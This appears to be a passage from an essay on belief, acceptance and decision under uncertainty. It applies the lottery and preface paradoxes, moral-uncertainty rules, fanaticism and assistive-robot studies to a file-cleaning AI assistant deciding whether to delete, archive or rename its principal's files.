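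An agent that followed Sherlock's example would consider where a high credence came from. Faced with 100 equally likely readings, it would reject the thirty-seventh if the principal's message or files counted against that reading in particular, but not just because there were 99 others. This avoids the lottery paradox but not the preface paradox, since the agent may have good specific evidence for each of its 50 assumptions.

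Ganson also uses an argument from the philosopher Robert Nozick that applies to full-credence agents. Before an agent can weigh anything, it has to take for granted which actions are available and which possibilities to consider. The file assistant's table has three actions and three hypotheses, and it omits countless remote alternatives. Giving each of those alternatives its own credence would require a larger table, which would also omit some. So the full-credence agent also accepts some things outright, and it can't use its expected values to check whether it was right to accept them.

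#### Beliefs that come and go

Schroeder (2017) raises another problem in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*. The stakes can change many times a day, so a belief that depends on them will keep appearing and disappearing even though the evidence stays the same.

His example is Sam, who is riding a Ferris wheel. Her credence that the seatbelt would hold her if she leaned out is 0.98 throughout. At the bottom, she would fall only four feet if it failed, and she believes that it would hold. At the top, a fall could kill her, and she suspends judgement. There she pays 2 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the belt would not hold. Back at the bottom, she believes that a bet on the belt holding is a sure winner, and she pays 99 cents for one that also pays $1. She has spent $1.01 on the two bets and will get back $1 either way.

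Schroeder grants that this trap works only on people whose beliefs affect their choices independently of their credences. Someone who bets by credence alone would never pay more than 98 cents for the second bet. But Sam would still be in an odd position, because at the bottom of the wheel she expects to give up a belief that she thinks is true, without learning anything new.

The file assistant could behave like Sam. It would accept the deletion hypothesis when forecasting disk space, drop it when handling the files, and accept it again for the next forecast. This does no harm if the assistant always chooses by its credences, but it could if the assistant wrote "the principal wants these files deleted" in its notes during the forecast and later treated the note as an established fact.

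Schroeder's solution is to treat a belief as a long-term policy of relying on something by default. Adopting a belief is then rational only if relying on it makes sense across all the occasions when it is likely to matter. One dangerous occasion needn't rule the belief out, because a person can keep it and override it that once, as in Ross and Schroeder's account. For example, someone can believe the bank will be open on Saturday and still queue on Friday when missing a mortgage payment would be disastrous.

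By contrast, wrongly believing that one isn't allergic to penicillin could be dangerous whenever one needs an antibiotic, and the alternatives have few drawbacks. Schroeder thinks one should wait for more evidence before forming this belief at all, and because the stakes stay high, one won't keep gaining and losing it.

An assistant that tidies the same principal's files every week is in the penicillin situation, because every clean-up risks permanent loss and archiving has few drawbacks. On Schroeder's account, it should not adopt "this principal wants old files deleted" as a default until its evidence is very strong. If it will face only one risky clean-up among many harmless uses of the hypothesis, it can adopt the default and take special care during that clean-up. The agent must therefore forecast how it will use the hypothesis, which is easier for a file assistant than for an agent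 that might be asked to do almost anything.

#### Bribes

Quanbeck and Worsnip object that pragmatic encroachment lets too many practical considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs. Its supporters want the consequences of missing a train to count, but not a bribe or a threat. In earlier work, Worsnip argued that none of the most promising principles separates the two kinds of consideration.

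This difficulty could easily arise for an AI agent. If its designers reward it for finishing jobs quickly, the reward gives it an incentive to accept a hypothesis early, much as a bribe would. If the threshold for acceptance depended on every practical benefit, this reward would lower it for a bad reason.

Quanbeck and Worsnip's own proposal limits the influence of such benefits. They think that evidence sometimes permits either believing something or suspending judgement, and that practical considerations may then decide between the two. A designer could imitate this by setting a minimum probability, unaffected by any reward, that the deletion hypothesis must reach before the assistant may accept it. Even then, possible harm to the principal could be a reason not to accept it.

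### Rules that keep closure

Two theories avoid the contradictions in both paradoxes while keeping closure. In each, whether an agent should accept a proposition depends on the whole pattern of its credences, not just on its credence in that proposition.

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory requires a belief to survive new evidence. Let $B$ be a set of hypotheses. In the simplest version of the theory, the agent may accept that the truth lies in $B$ if its credence in $B$ would stay above one half after learning anything compatible with $B$. The worst such news would leave only the least likely member of $B$ and everything outside it. So when the list of hypotheses is finite, the condition is that each member of $B$ has to be more probable than all the hypotheses outside $B$ put together:

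$$P(h) > P(\text{not } B) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } B.$$

The file assistant can accept deletion alone, because deletion's probability of 0.6 is more than the other two hypotheses' combined 0.4. It can also more cautiously accept only "deletion or archiving", because archiving, the less likely of the two, has a probability of 0.3, which is more than renaming's 0.1. Either way, it accepts everything that follows from the hypothesis it chose, and the result is always consistent. Leitgeb's theory also keeps a form of the Lockean thesis, in which the threshold depends on the agent's other credences.

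When 100 readings are equally likely, none is more probable than even one excluded reading, so the agent can't rule any out. This solves the lottery paradox by making the agent suspend judgement. The same caution is much less desirable in the 50-step job. If the agent's list contains every combination of true and false assumptions, it can rule out only the one in which all 50 are false. Rott (2017) argues in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life.

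Lin and Kelly (2012) use a rule based on odds, which Isaac Levi first proposed. The agent rejects any hypothesis that is too many times less likely than the most likely one. Suppose the limit is a factor of five. If deletion is twice as likely as archiving and six times as likely as renaming, the file assistant rejects renaming and accepts "deletion or archiving". In the lottery, every reading is equally likely, so the agent rejects none.

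According to Douven and Rott, Rott calculated how often randomly chosen credences would produce an informative set of beliefs under each theory, and Lin and Kelly's theory did so much more often than Leitgeb's. But the beliefs it produces can be consistent and still probably wrong. In the 50-step job, the most likely combination is that every assumption is true, and each combination with one false assumption is 49 times less likely. With a limit of five, the agent rejects all the alternatives one by one and accepts that all 50 assumptions are true, at a credence of only 0.36.

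The theories also differ in how an agent responds to correction. Suppose the assistant has accepted "deletion or archiving" and the principal says, "Don't delete anything." On Leitgeb's theory, the assistant keeps what it accepted, adds the new information and concludes that the principal wants archiving. Lin and Kelly combine their rule with Yoav Shoham's method of revising beliefs. Without deletion, archiving is only three times as likely as renaming, so the assistant considers renaming possible again. That seems better, because the assistant had dismissed renaming only by comparison with deletion, which the principal has now ruled out.

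What each theory lets the assistant accept depends on how the hypotheses are listed. If the list splits deletion into three versions with a probability of 0.2 each, Leitgeb's theory no longer lets the assistant accept deletion. Under Lin and Kelly's rule, the other hypotheses are then compared with archiving, at 0.3, and renaming is not ruled out because it is a third as probable.

Neither theory takes payoffs into account, so an agent can choose a worse action even when what it accepts is very probable. In the earlier case, archiving was slightly better than deleting, although the assistant's credences were 0.96 for deletion, 0.03 for archiving and 0.01 for renaming. An assistant using Leitgeb's theory cautiously could accept "deletion or archiving" at 0.99. If it then ignored renaming and rescaled the other two credences to add up to 1, deleting would appear to be worth about 8.5 and archiving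 about 8.1, so it would delete. It would have ignored the hypothesis under which deletion would do the most harm.

### Giving up closure, or keeping it for premises

Kyburg responded to the lottery by keeping the threshold and dropping the rule that accepted claims can always be combined. The agent accepts that each reading is wrong, but not that they all are. At a threshold of 0.95, it may accept that any given five of the 100 readings are all wrong, because its credence in that is exactly 0.95, but it may not accept this of six. In the 50-step job, it may rely on two of its assumptions together, with a credence of 0.96, but not on three, with a credence of 0.94. Because it checks its credence in the combined claim, it never contradicts itself by adding up small risks, but it can hardly reason in several steps without going back to its credences.

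*The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) also builds on the Lockean thesis, and uses versions of both paradoxes to work out exactly how belief relates to confidence. For example, if a person believes that each ticket will lose in a lottery with 20 tickets but not in one with 19, their threshold for belief lies between about 0.947 and 0.95. One could test an agent in the same way by varying the number of equally likely readings.

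Critics think that arguments lose their force if we give up closure. Dellsén describes an author whose critic shows that several claims in her book together entail a controversial conclusion. It would be outrageous for her to reply that she stands by every claim but isn't committed to the conclusion. Defenders of the Lockean thesis answer that the threshold for belief still limits what she can believe about the conclusion. If the threshold is 0.9 and three independent claims each meet it, her credence that the conclusion is false can be at most 0.271, so she can't believe that it is false. Dellsén points out that this limit no longer applies once there are 22 claims, and that it never explains why she should accept the conclusion. Two independent claims with credences of 0.94 each meet the 0.9 threshold, but the credence that both are true is only 0.88.

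He therefore gives up closure and consistency as requirements on belief and applies them to acceptance instead. Building on Cohen's distinction, he argues that they govern what people treat as given when they try to understand something. A scientist can't explain anything with contradictory premises and has to be free to draw conclusions from several premises at once, but may privately doubt that all of them are true.

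The obvious way to extend this to an agent is to apply the two requirements within a single plan. Given 100 readings, the agent could believe that each is probably wrong, but it could not use all 100 of those beliefs as premises. In the 50-step job, it could treat every assumption as true while working and draw conclusions from any number of them together. Its credences outside the plan would not change. When it finished, it could tell the principal that there was only a 36 per cent chance that every assumption had been right, and suggest checking the folders it was least sure of.

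This fits a long task better than refusing to combine premises, and it is more honest than accepting that everything went well. But the agent can't use it to choose its starting premises, because a plan based on deletion can be as consistent as one based on archiving.

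## Weighing every hypothesis when choosing an action

An agent that plans from accepted premises must choose which premises to start from. The main argument for using full credences instead is that sometimes it shouldn't start from any of them, because the best action given its uncertainty may not be the best under any single hypothesis.

The standard example comes from Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988), which cites the philosopher Donald Regan for it. Floodwater is rising around ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. There is time to close only one of three floodgates.

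| Action | Miners in shaft A (0.5) | Miners in shaft B (0.5) | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Close gate 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Close gate 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Parfit thinks we ought to close gate 3, although anyone who knew where the miners were would close a different gate and save one more life. He calls an act objectively right if we ought to do it given all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if we ought to do it given what we have reason to believe. Closing gate 3 is subjectively right even though it is certain to be objectively wrong, so the subjectively right act need not be the one most likely to be objectively right. Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, links the recent interest in the example to a 2010 article by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane.

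If the credence in shaft A is $p$, closing gate 1 saves $10p$ miners on average, which is more than the nine saved by closing gate 3 only when $p$ is above 0.9. A best-hypothesis agent closes gate 1 as soon as $p$ passes 0.5. Requiring a credence of 0.9 before it acts on a hypothesis would prevent that mistake, but the agent would still need a reason to close gate 3 when neither credence is that high, and neither hypothesis provides one.

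In the file example, archiving is the best action if the principal wants archiving, but some useful actions aren't the best under any hypothesis. Suppose the assistant could also move the files to a holding folder that empties itself after thirty days. This scores 9 if the principal wants deletion, 9 if they want archiving (because they have a month to retrieve the files) and 3 if they want renaming. Its expected payoff is 8.4, which is higher than archiving's 8. But a best-hypothesis agent will never use the holding folder, whatever its credences are, because some other action scores 10 under each hypothesis.

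### The premises of the argument

The argument for full credences has four premises:

1. An agent should choose on the evidence it has when it acts.
2. Payoffs under different hypotheses can go on one scale.
3. An action is worth the average of its payoffs, weighted by the agent's credences.
4. Sometimes the action with the highest average is not the best one under any hypothesis.

It follows that an agent that always does what would be best under some hypothesis will sometimes pass over a better action.

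The miners case establishes the last premise by arithmetic. The premise about evidence is hard to deny, because an agent can't act on facts it doesn't have. Averaging is more controversial, but the miners case doesn't depend much on it. Anyone who thinks saving nine people for certain is better than an even chance of saving ten or nobody will prefer gate 3. Someone who gave extra weight to bad outcomes would agree.

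In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue against accepting averaging for uncertainty about facts, such as which shaft the miners are in, while rejecting it for uncertainty about what is worth wanting. In one of their examples, Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual matter, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. They find it bizarre that, if the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

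An assistant could easily be in Sophie's position. It may suspect that deleting a folder would do harm but not know whether that is because someone still uses the files or because the principal is attached to them. If it weighed the first possibility by its probability but ignored the second whenever it was unlikely, its choice would depend on how it happened to classify its doubt.

### My Favourite Theory

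Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about what people should do when unsure which moral theory is true. Edward Gracely proposed in 1996 that people should follow the theory most likely to be right. This rule, known as My Favourite Theory, applies the best-hypothesis policy to moral theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014.

*Moral Uncertainty* defends the rival rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it, all things considered. The rule uses the full-credence formula but replaces payoffs with choiceworthiness.

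In the book's version of the miners case, Susan has to decide how to use a medicine. She is evenly split between thinking that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and thinking that it has significant value. Two of her three options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. The book recommends the third option, which My Favourite Theory can never recommend.

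Jacob Ross, who later developed the theory of belief with Schroeder, suggested in 2006 that the main question under moral uncertainty is which theories to accept, where accepting a theory means aiming to choose whatever would be best if it were true. But Susan is certain that her best option is wrong, so she should not accept any theory to which she gives any credence. One could reply that she should accept a compromise theory that recommends hedging, but *Moral Uncertainty* asks why she should accept a theory she knows to be false. An assistant could also invent a hypothesis that its principal wants a thirty-day holding folder, but it would have no evidence for this and would have to compute the averages first to know which hypothesis to invent.

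My Favourite Theory also has the problem that splitting a hypothesis can change which one comes first. Gustafsson and Torpman's solution was to count two theories as one only if the person is certain they will never face a choice on which the theories disagree. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that this leaves people with very little credence in any one theory. In its example, Tracy has a credence of 0.98 in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her credence is spread over 98 versions at 0.01 each. Her remaining 0.02 is in utilitarianism, which is therefore her favourite theory, and under the rule she must follow it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism disagree with it.

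Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, has given up the rule but still thinks this objection fails. If the objection depends on the 98 versions belonging together, he says, then there is a proper way to group theories after all, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Otherwise the objection must rest on adding up the credence that supports each option. That amounts to a different rule, My Favourite Option, under which people choose the action most likely to be right. Following it can lead them through a series of choices that leaves them worse off.

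My Favourite Option isn't affected by how finely someone divides the hypotheses, but it still ignores how bad the mistakes are, so an agent that follows it deletes the files.

### Whether payoffs under different hypotheses share a scale

The file example compares a gain of 2 under one hypothesis with a loss of 50 under another. If those numbers are in different units, the expected value of −16 is meaningless. My Favourite Theory was appealing partly because it requires no such comparisons.

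Gustafsson still thinks comparisons between moral theories look arbitrary. For example, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. If one unit of the total counts the same as one unit of the average, average utilitarianism will hardly ever affect a decision, because most choices barely change the average. Any other ratio seems even harder to justify.

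The defence in *Moral Uncertainty* is that moral theories are all about the same property, choiceworthiness, much as two theories about an object's mass are both about mass. Gustafsson replies that this only moves the problem. On a universal scale, utilitarianism would have one version on which everything matters a certain amount and another on which everything matters twice as much. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so any division of credence between them would be arbitrary.

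Hypotheses about a principal are easier to compare, because they usually concern how much one person cares about things. If the principal spent a weekend recovering lost files last year, that is evidence that losing files matters a great deal to them. Attitudes to risk also help. *Moral Uncertainty* uses them to estimate what is at stake in Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give away much of their income. It would clearly be wrong to refuse to spend $3,200 to save a drowning child, and *Moral Uncertainty* argues that refusing would still be wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of saving the child. It treats a one-in-a-hundred chance as a much less clear case. So if Singer is right, not giving is at least ten times as bad as losing the money would be if he is mistaken, but perhaps less than a hundred times as bad. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's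 view should therefore give, and someone with a credence below 0.01 may not have to.

An assistant could ask its principal the same kind of question. Suppose the principal would let it delete old files without checking as long as the chance that the principal wanted the files archived was below 1 in 26. A mistaken deletion must then be 25 times as bad for the principal as a correct one is good, which matches the 50 and the 2 in the table. This is harder when the principal is an organisation whose members want different things, since there may be no one person whose attitude to risk can be used to compare the stakes under different hypotheses.

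The scale doesn't have to be exact, either. The assistant could have exaggerated all the payoffs under the archiving and renaming hypotheses by a factor of up to 21, relative to those under the deletion hypothesis, and archiving would still be the best action.

#### A case that needs no shared scale

Gustafsson abandoned My Favourite Theory because in one case it does badly according to every moral theory the person takes seriously. Someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two moral theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. She will then have to choose between a risky action, worth 5 according to the theory the argument favours and 1 according to the other, and a safe action, worth 4 according to both.

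My Favourite Theory will tell her to take the risk whichever way the argument goes. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it, so by that theory's own measure her plan is worth

$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4.$$

The figure is the same under the second theory, measured in that theory's own units. Always choosing the safe action is worth 4 under either theory. She can therefore know in advance, without comparing the two theories' units, that her plan has a worse expected result than that one, whichever theory is true.

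For readers who may find it odd that the news determines which choice she faces, Gustafsson gives a longer version in which it doesn't. With the same change in credence, My Favourite Theory scores 5.3 against 6 in that version. He also considers letting her settle on a plan at the start and stick to it. This would avoid the loss, but she would have to ignore the new argument, and he sees no reason to privilege the time when she made the plan.

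Several rules for weighing theories without comparing their units have the same trouble. One of them rescales each theory's values so that its best available action scores 1 and its worst scores 0. With only two actions, the gap between them is always 1, so the rule picks whichever action the more likely theory favors. In the file example, with all three actions available, the rule gives archiving 0.86 and deleting 0.6. Without renaming, it gives deleting 0.6 and archiving 0.4, so the assistant would switch from archiving the files to deleting them, even though it would not have chosen renaming anyway.

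According to Gustafsson, maximising expected value avoids the trap as long as the exchange rate between theories stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. He concludes that it might still be the best approach, though he does not rule out that rationality requires being certain of one moral theory. An agent that uses full credences should therefore keep the same exchange rate between hypotheses across decisions, and change it only when it learns something about how much its principal cares.

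### When a tiny credence dominates

Suppose the assistant considers one more hypothesis, with a credence of 0.001. On this hypothesis, the principal has a legal duty to keep these particular files off the archive server, and archiving them would cost 100,000. Deleting or renaming them would score 0. The assistant reduces its other credences slightly to make room, and the expected payoffs become:

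- archiving: $0.999 \times 8 - 0.001 \times 100{,}000 \approx -92$
- deleting: $0.999 \times (-16) \approx -16$
- renaming: $0.999 \times 1.9 \approx 1.9$

The assistant now renames the files, although its credence that the principal wants this is only about 0.1. A best-hypothesis agent would ignore the new hypothesis and delete the files as before.

This result is fine if the credence of 0.001 is well founded. People buy insurance against losses less likely than that. But the decision depends on a number that hardly anyone could estimate, which should worry us. Archiving becomes the best action again if the credence is below about 0.00006, and an assistant is unlikely to have evidence that distinguishes 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 20,000. Anyone who can persuade the assistant to consider an alarming enough story could also control what it does.

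Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty call this the fanaticism problem. *Moral Uncertainty* illustrates it with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which strongly favours lying, and 0.01 in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If lying is infinitely wrong under the absolutist theory, its expected choiceworthiness is negative infinity, and would be even if his credence in that theory were one in a billion.

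Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both of his options then have a chance of being infinitely wrong, so the rule can't recommend either.

With finite payoffs, opposing hypotheses can cancel out. Suppose the assistant also has a credence of 0.001 that a court has ordered the principal to put the files in the archive, so that deleting or renaming them would score −100,000 and archiving them would score 0. All three actions now have large negative expected payoffs, but archiving has the highest, at about −92 compared with −98 for renaming. This result depends on the two small credences being nearly equal, and the assistant has little evidence about either.

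Ross suggested that we could respond to fanaticism either by accepting the conclusion or by holding that nobody should have more than an infinitesimal credence in a fanatical theory. *Moral Uncertainty* rejects both responses. A credence of 0 would mean that no evidence could change one's mind, and even an infinitesimal credence seems overconfident when serious philosophers have held absolutist views.

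The book's main reply is that the same problem affects uncertainty about facts. For example, nobody should completely rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. Whatever solves the problem for facts will probably solve it for values. This is a fair reply to someone who uses expected value for facts and objects to it only for values, but an agent can't use it to decide what to do about the archive server.

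A common proposal is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. If no payoff could be lower than −1,000, the new hypothesis would reduce the value of archiving only to about 7, so the assistant would archive the files. But it would treat a loss of 100,000 as no worse than a loss of 1,000, even when the larger loss was likely. *Moral Uncertainty* says that such limits also lead to bizarre recommendations when someone is already close to the limit.

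The book also suggests treating absolutism as a theory that only ranks actions, with no measure of how much worse one is than another. Another suggestion is for Doug to be uncertain about the exchange rate between absolutism and utilitarianism. The infinity arises if saving a life has the same value under both theories, because under absolutism lying must then be infinitely worse than letting someone die. If instead lying is equally bad under both, saving a life is only a tie-breaker under absolutism but enormously important under utilitarianism. Doug should then lie even if his credence in this second comparison is as low as one 99th of his credence in absolutism.

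A more practical approach is to leave a remote hypothesis out of the calculation until the agent has a specific reason to include it, such as a legal notice in the folder. Every agent has to leave some possibilities out anyway. But leaving a hypothesis out is a form of acceptance, and it can fail in the same way as other forms if the agent misses the warning.

### Robots that weigh every goal

Engineers have compared the two approaches in robots that help a person without being told what the person is trying to do. Javdani and colleagues ran three of the early studies. In two of them, the person steered a robot arm with joysticks, and the main alternative to weighing every goal was blending, a predict-then-act method.

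A blending robot predicts the person's most likely goal and works out the movement $a$ that would be best for it. The person's own command is $u$. The robot then carries out a mixture of the two,

$$\alpha a + (1-\alpha)u,$$

where $\alpha$ rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction. In these studies, confidence depended on how close the hand was to the nearest target, and beyond a certain distance it was zero, so the robot gave no help. Blending has another weakness, which is that nobody checks the mixture itself. If the person steers to the left of a glass and the robot to the right, the average of the two may go straight into it.

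The method of Javdani and colleagues, called hindsight optimisation, doesn't choose a goal. Let $Q_g(x,u,a)$ be the total cost of making movement $a$ now, when the arm is at $x$ and the person's command is $u$, and then acting as well as possible for goal $g$. The robot looks for the movement with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{g} P(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a).$$

This is the full-credence formula with costs instead of payoffs. It is an approximation, because an exact solution would also account for how each movement affects what the robot learns later, which is too hard to compute for continuous movements. Hindsight optimisation assumes that the robot will know the goal as soon as it has made its next movement, so the robot never moves just to gain information. This simplification makes the method fast enough to run 50 times a second.

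The robot updates its credence in each goal by Bayes' rule, assuming that the more efficiently a command serves the person's goal, the more likely they are to give it. It counts only the person's commands as evidence, not the arm's resulting motion. The robot's own help partly causes that motion, so counting it would make the robot more confident in the goal it already favoured for no good reason.

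#### Grasping objects

In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped each object once with each of the two methods. With the method that weighed every goal, they were faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they felt less in control than with blending (p = 0.007).

They also tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (weighing every goal), although this could have been chance. One participant said they were a little faster with the new method but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Another said that it did unexpected things, which is one reason an agent might commit to a goal that people can predict. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot's help, even in directions where it would have moved the same way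 if it had known their goal. They may therefore have disliked the route it took, which knowing the goal for certain wouldn't have fixed.

#### Spearing food

Javdani and colleagues' feeding study set a harder task than grasping. In it, 23 people tried to position a fork over one of three bites of food. Participants used the two methods from the grasping study, and also used the arm with no assistance and with full autonomy, where the robot chose a bite itself. The joystick could control only two kinds of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes to turn the fork and move it.

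Weighing every goal led to more successful attempts than blending, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0498). People also finished faster, with fewer mode switches and less joystick movement (p < 0.001 for each). They took 18.5 seconds on average, less time than the blending robot usually needed before it started to help. Eight of the 22 people included in the analysis never switched modes. This time participants ranked the method above blending (p = 0.006), even though they again felt less in control.

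The difference probably comes from when the help arrived. Turning the fork was the most tedious part of the job, and people had usually turned it themselves by the time the blending robot was confident. Blending was not significantly better than no assistance in success rate, time or mode switches.

Full autonomy was the fastest, but participants tended to prefer having no assistance, and one complained that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Weighing every goal also caused problems when the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, because the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

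#### Wrapping gifts

In the shared-workspace study, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. The robot had to avoid the box the person was working on. It either followed a fixed order, took into account every box the person might choose next, or used a predict-then-act method. With predict-then-act, it waited until it was 50 per cent confident of the person's next box, then chose a different box and stamped it without watching the person further.

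Among the 26 people whose trials counted, the robot came too close to the person in 12 trials with the fixed order, 8 with predict-then-act, and none when it weighed every box. Weighing every box was slower, partly because the other two methods could use a better motion planner. The whole job took 65.9 seconds on average, against 60.6 for predict-then-act and 58.6 for the fixed order. People rated the robot lower when there was a collision, but their ratings otherwise didn't depend on the method.

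These results support weighing every goal over waiting for confidence and then committing, but they are weaker evidence about the best-hypothesis policy. The blending robot did badly at feeding largely because it waited, and the gift-wrapping robot may have got in people's way because it stopped watching them rather than because it had considered only one box. A robot that acted on its most likely goal from the start, and chose again 50 times a second, would have neither fault, but Javdani and colleagues did not test one. At feeding, it might have done nearly as well as their robot that weighed every goal, because turning the fork downwards was right for every bite.

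## Why commitment can help an agent with limited time and long plans

The robot that helped people spear food could weigh every goal 50 times a second because there were only three bites on the plate and it ignored anything it might learn later. But if a file assistant has 50 connected yes-or-no questions about a project, such as whether each folder is still in use, there are $2^{50}$ combinations of answers, or about a thousand trillion. It may have to assume some of the answers to finish.

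### Ignoring small chances of error

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which facts directly affect the probabilities of which others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This result concerns the hardest cases. Updating three credences takes only a few multiplications, and large networks become easier when many of the facts are known. An agent that treats 40 of its 50 yes-or-no answers as settled has 1,024 combinations left to consider.

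Several philosophers think this is why people have outright beliefs as well as credences. Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, gives the example of someone who wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but can't remember where the match is. Their credence is 0.48 that it's in New York, 0.48 that it's in Boston and 0.04 that it's in Los Angeles. The chances of rain in those cities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, so the exact answer is 0.772. If they take it for granted that the match isn't in Los Angeles, they can just average the other two chances and get 0.8.

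The error is $0.04 \times (0.8 - 0.1) = 0.028$, which is the ignored credence multiplied by the difference that being in Los Angeles would make to the probability. Payoffs, unlike probabilities, can differ by more than 1. When the assistant ignored its credence of 0.01 in renaming and wrongly chose deletion, it overestimated the payoff of deleting by $0.01 \times (8.5 + 100)$, or about 1.1. An agent therefore needs some idea of the worst that could happen under a hypothesis before ignoring that hypothesis. Staffel accepts that ignoring small risks is a bad idea when the stakes are high. For example, someone deciding whether to buy travel insurance shouldn't assume they won't have an accident.

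This argument supports rounding a credence of 0.96 up to 1 when little is at stake, but it hardly supports the best-hypothesis policy, under which the file assistant rounds 0.6 up to 1 and ignores possibilities with a total credence of 0.4.

#### Whether ignoring possibilities saves any work

Staffel also raises a puzzle about the idea that beliefs simplify reasoning. To obey the laws of probability, someone who stops considering Los Angeles has to raise the other two credences from 0.48 to 0.5 and adjust every other credence that depends on the location, as though they had learned that the match was somewhere else. Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalization. In general it is as hard to compute as updating on real evidence, so doing it whenever their assumptions changed would use up much of the effort that the assumptions were supposed to save.

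Staffel concludes that people don't do this, and that no sensible norm could require them to. She compares such a norm to a university's rule that students may use the bikes it provides for crossing campus faster, but may not ride them above walking speed. People probably use less demanding methods that leave their credences slightly inconsistent. For example, someone might round a credence of 0.96 in $A$ up to 1 but keep credences of 0.86 in "$A$ and $B$" and 0.10 in "$A$ but not $B$", which still add up to 0.96. Staffel thinks such inconsistencies do little harm if people round only high credences.

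Kinney (2025), in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, replies with a form of pseudo-conditionalization that is feasible to compute. It relies on outright beliefs about which propositions influence the probabilities of which others. For example, a file assistant might believe that whether one folder is in use doesn't affect the probability that another is. It could then consider the 50 folders one at a time, with two possibilities for each. Yan Lin (2013) describes a related technique from computer science, which removes the irrelevant parts of a network and splits the rest into overlapping pieces. This makes updating possible in some networks that were otherwise too complex.

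Beliefs about influence can be wrong too. The 50 assumptions behind the clean-up had only a 0.36 chance of all being true because they were independent. If they all depended on whether the same project list was up to date, the chance could be as high as 0.98. Still, an agent with such beliefs commits only to a view of how its uncertainties are connected, and can remain uncertain about what its principal wants.

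#### Whether credences can do the same job

Dinges (2021) argues in *Beliefs don't simplify our reasoning, credences do* that credences simplify reasoning at least as well as beliefs. On his view, someone with a high enough credence in a claim is already disposed to treat it as true. He points out that people would leave Los Angeles out of the tennis calculation even though they wouldn't assert that the match isn't in Los Angeles, which suggests that they don't outright believe that it isn't.

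In *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, Palmira argues that a credence of 0.9 in a claim leaves open the possibility that the claim is false, so only an attitude that represents the claim as true can remove that possibility from a calculation. Belief and acceptance are both such attitudes. For example, a logician who thinks a formula is false can accept it during a proof to derive a contradiction from it.

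The designer of an agent doesn't have to settle this dispute. A program can ignore every hypothesis below a chosen credence during one calculation and keep all its credences in memory for the next. The result is the same whether we say the program believed something, accepted it or rounded a credence.

#### Planning several steps ahead

The best-hypothesis policy saves less computation than one might expect, because the agent still has to find the most probable hypothesis. Finding it is also NP-hard when each hypothesis is a combination of answers in a network.

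The policy saves more when the agent plans ahead. If the goal is known and actions have predictable results, a plan can be a single sequence of actions. A plan that fully accounts for uncertainty has to specify what to do after everything the agent might learn. If the agent might learn one of three things at each of ten points, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of events.

Even here, the agent could plan for each goal separately, as the feeding robot does. With three goals, this takes about three times as much planning as committing to one. The agent takes every goal into account, but it never acts in order to learn.

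### Keeping to a plan

Bratman's best-known argument for commitment is about intentions. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that deliberation takes time. While an agent is working out the best thing to do, the world may change so much that its answer is no longer useful.

Plans reduce how much an agent has to think about. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting can concentrate on how to get there, ignore any option that would make her miss it, and arrange the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. She can also leave details for later, just as someone can plan to buy a book without deciding whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. But plans help in this way only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering them.

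Bratman and colleagues therefore propose an agent with a filter that discards options incompatible with its existing plans. The filter has to be much quicker than full deliberation, even if it sometimes discards the wrong options. A filter override detects problems and opportunities important enough to justify reconsidering a plan. If the override is too sensitive, the agent is always deliberating, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent continues with plans it should stop to reconsider.

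Suppose the file assistant has started archiving files. Its filter would reject the option of deleting them to free more space, without recalculating expected payoffs. A message from the principal, a legal notice in a folder or an error on the archive server might trigger its override. The assistant would then deliberate, and might still decide to continue.

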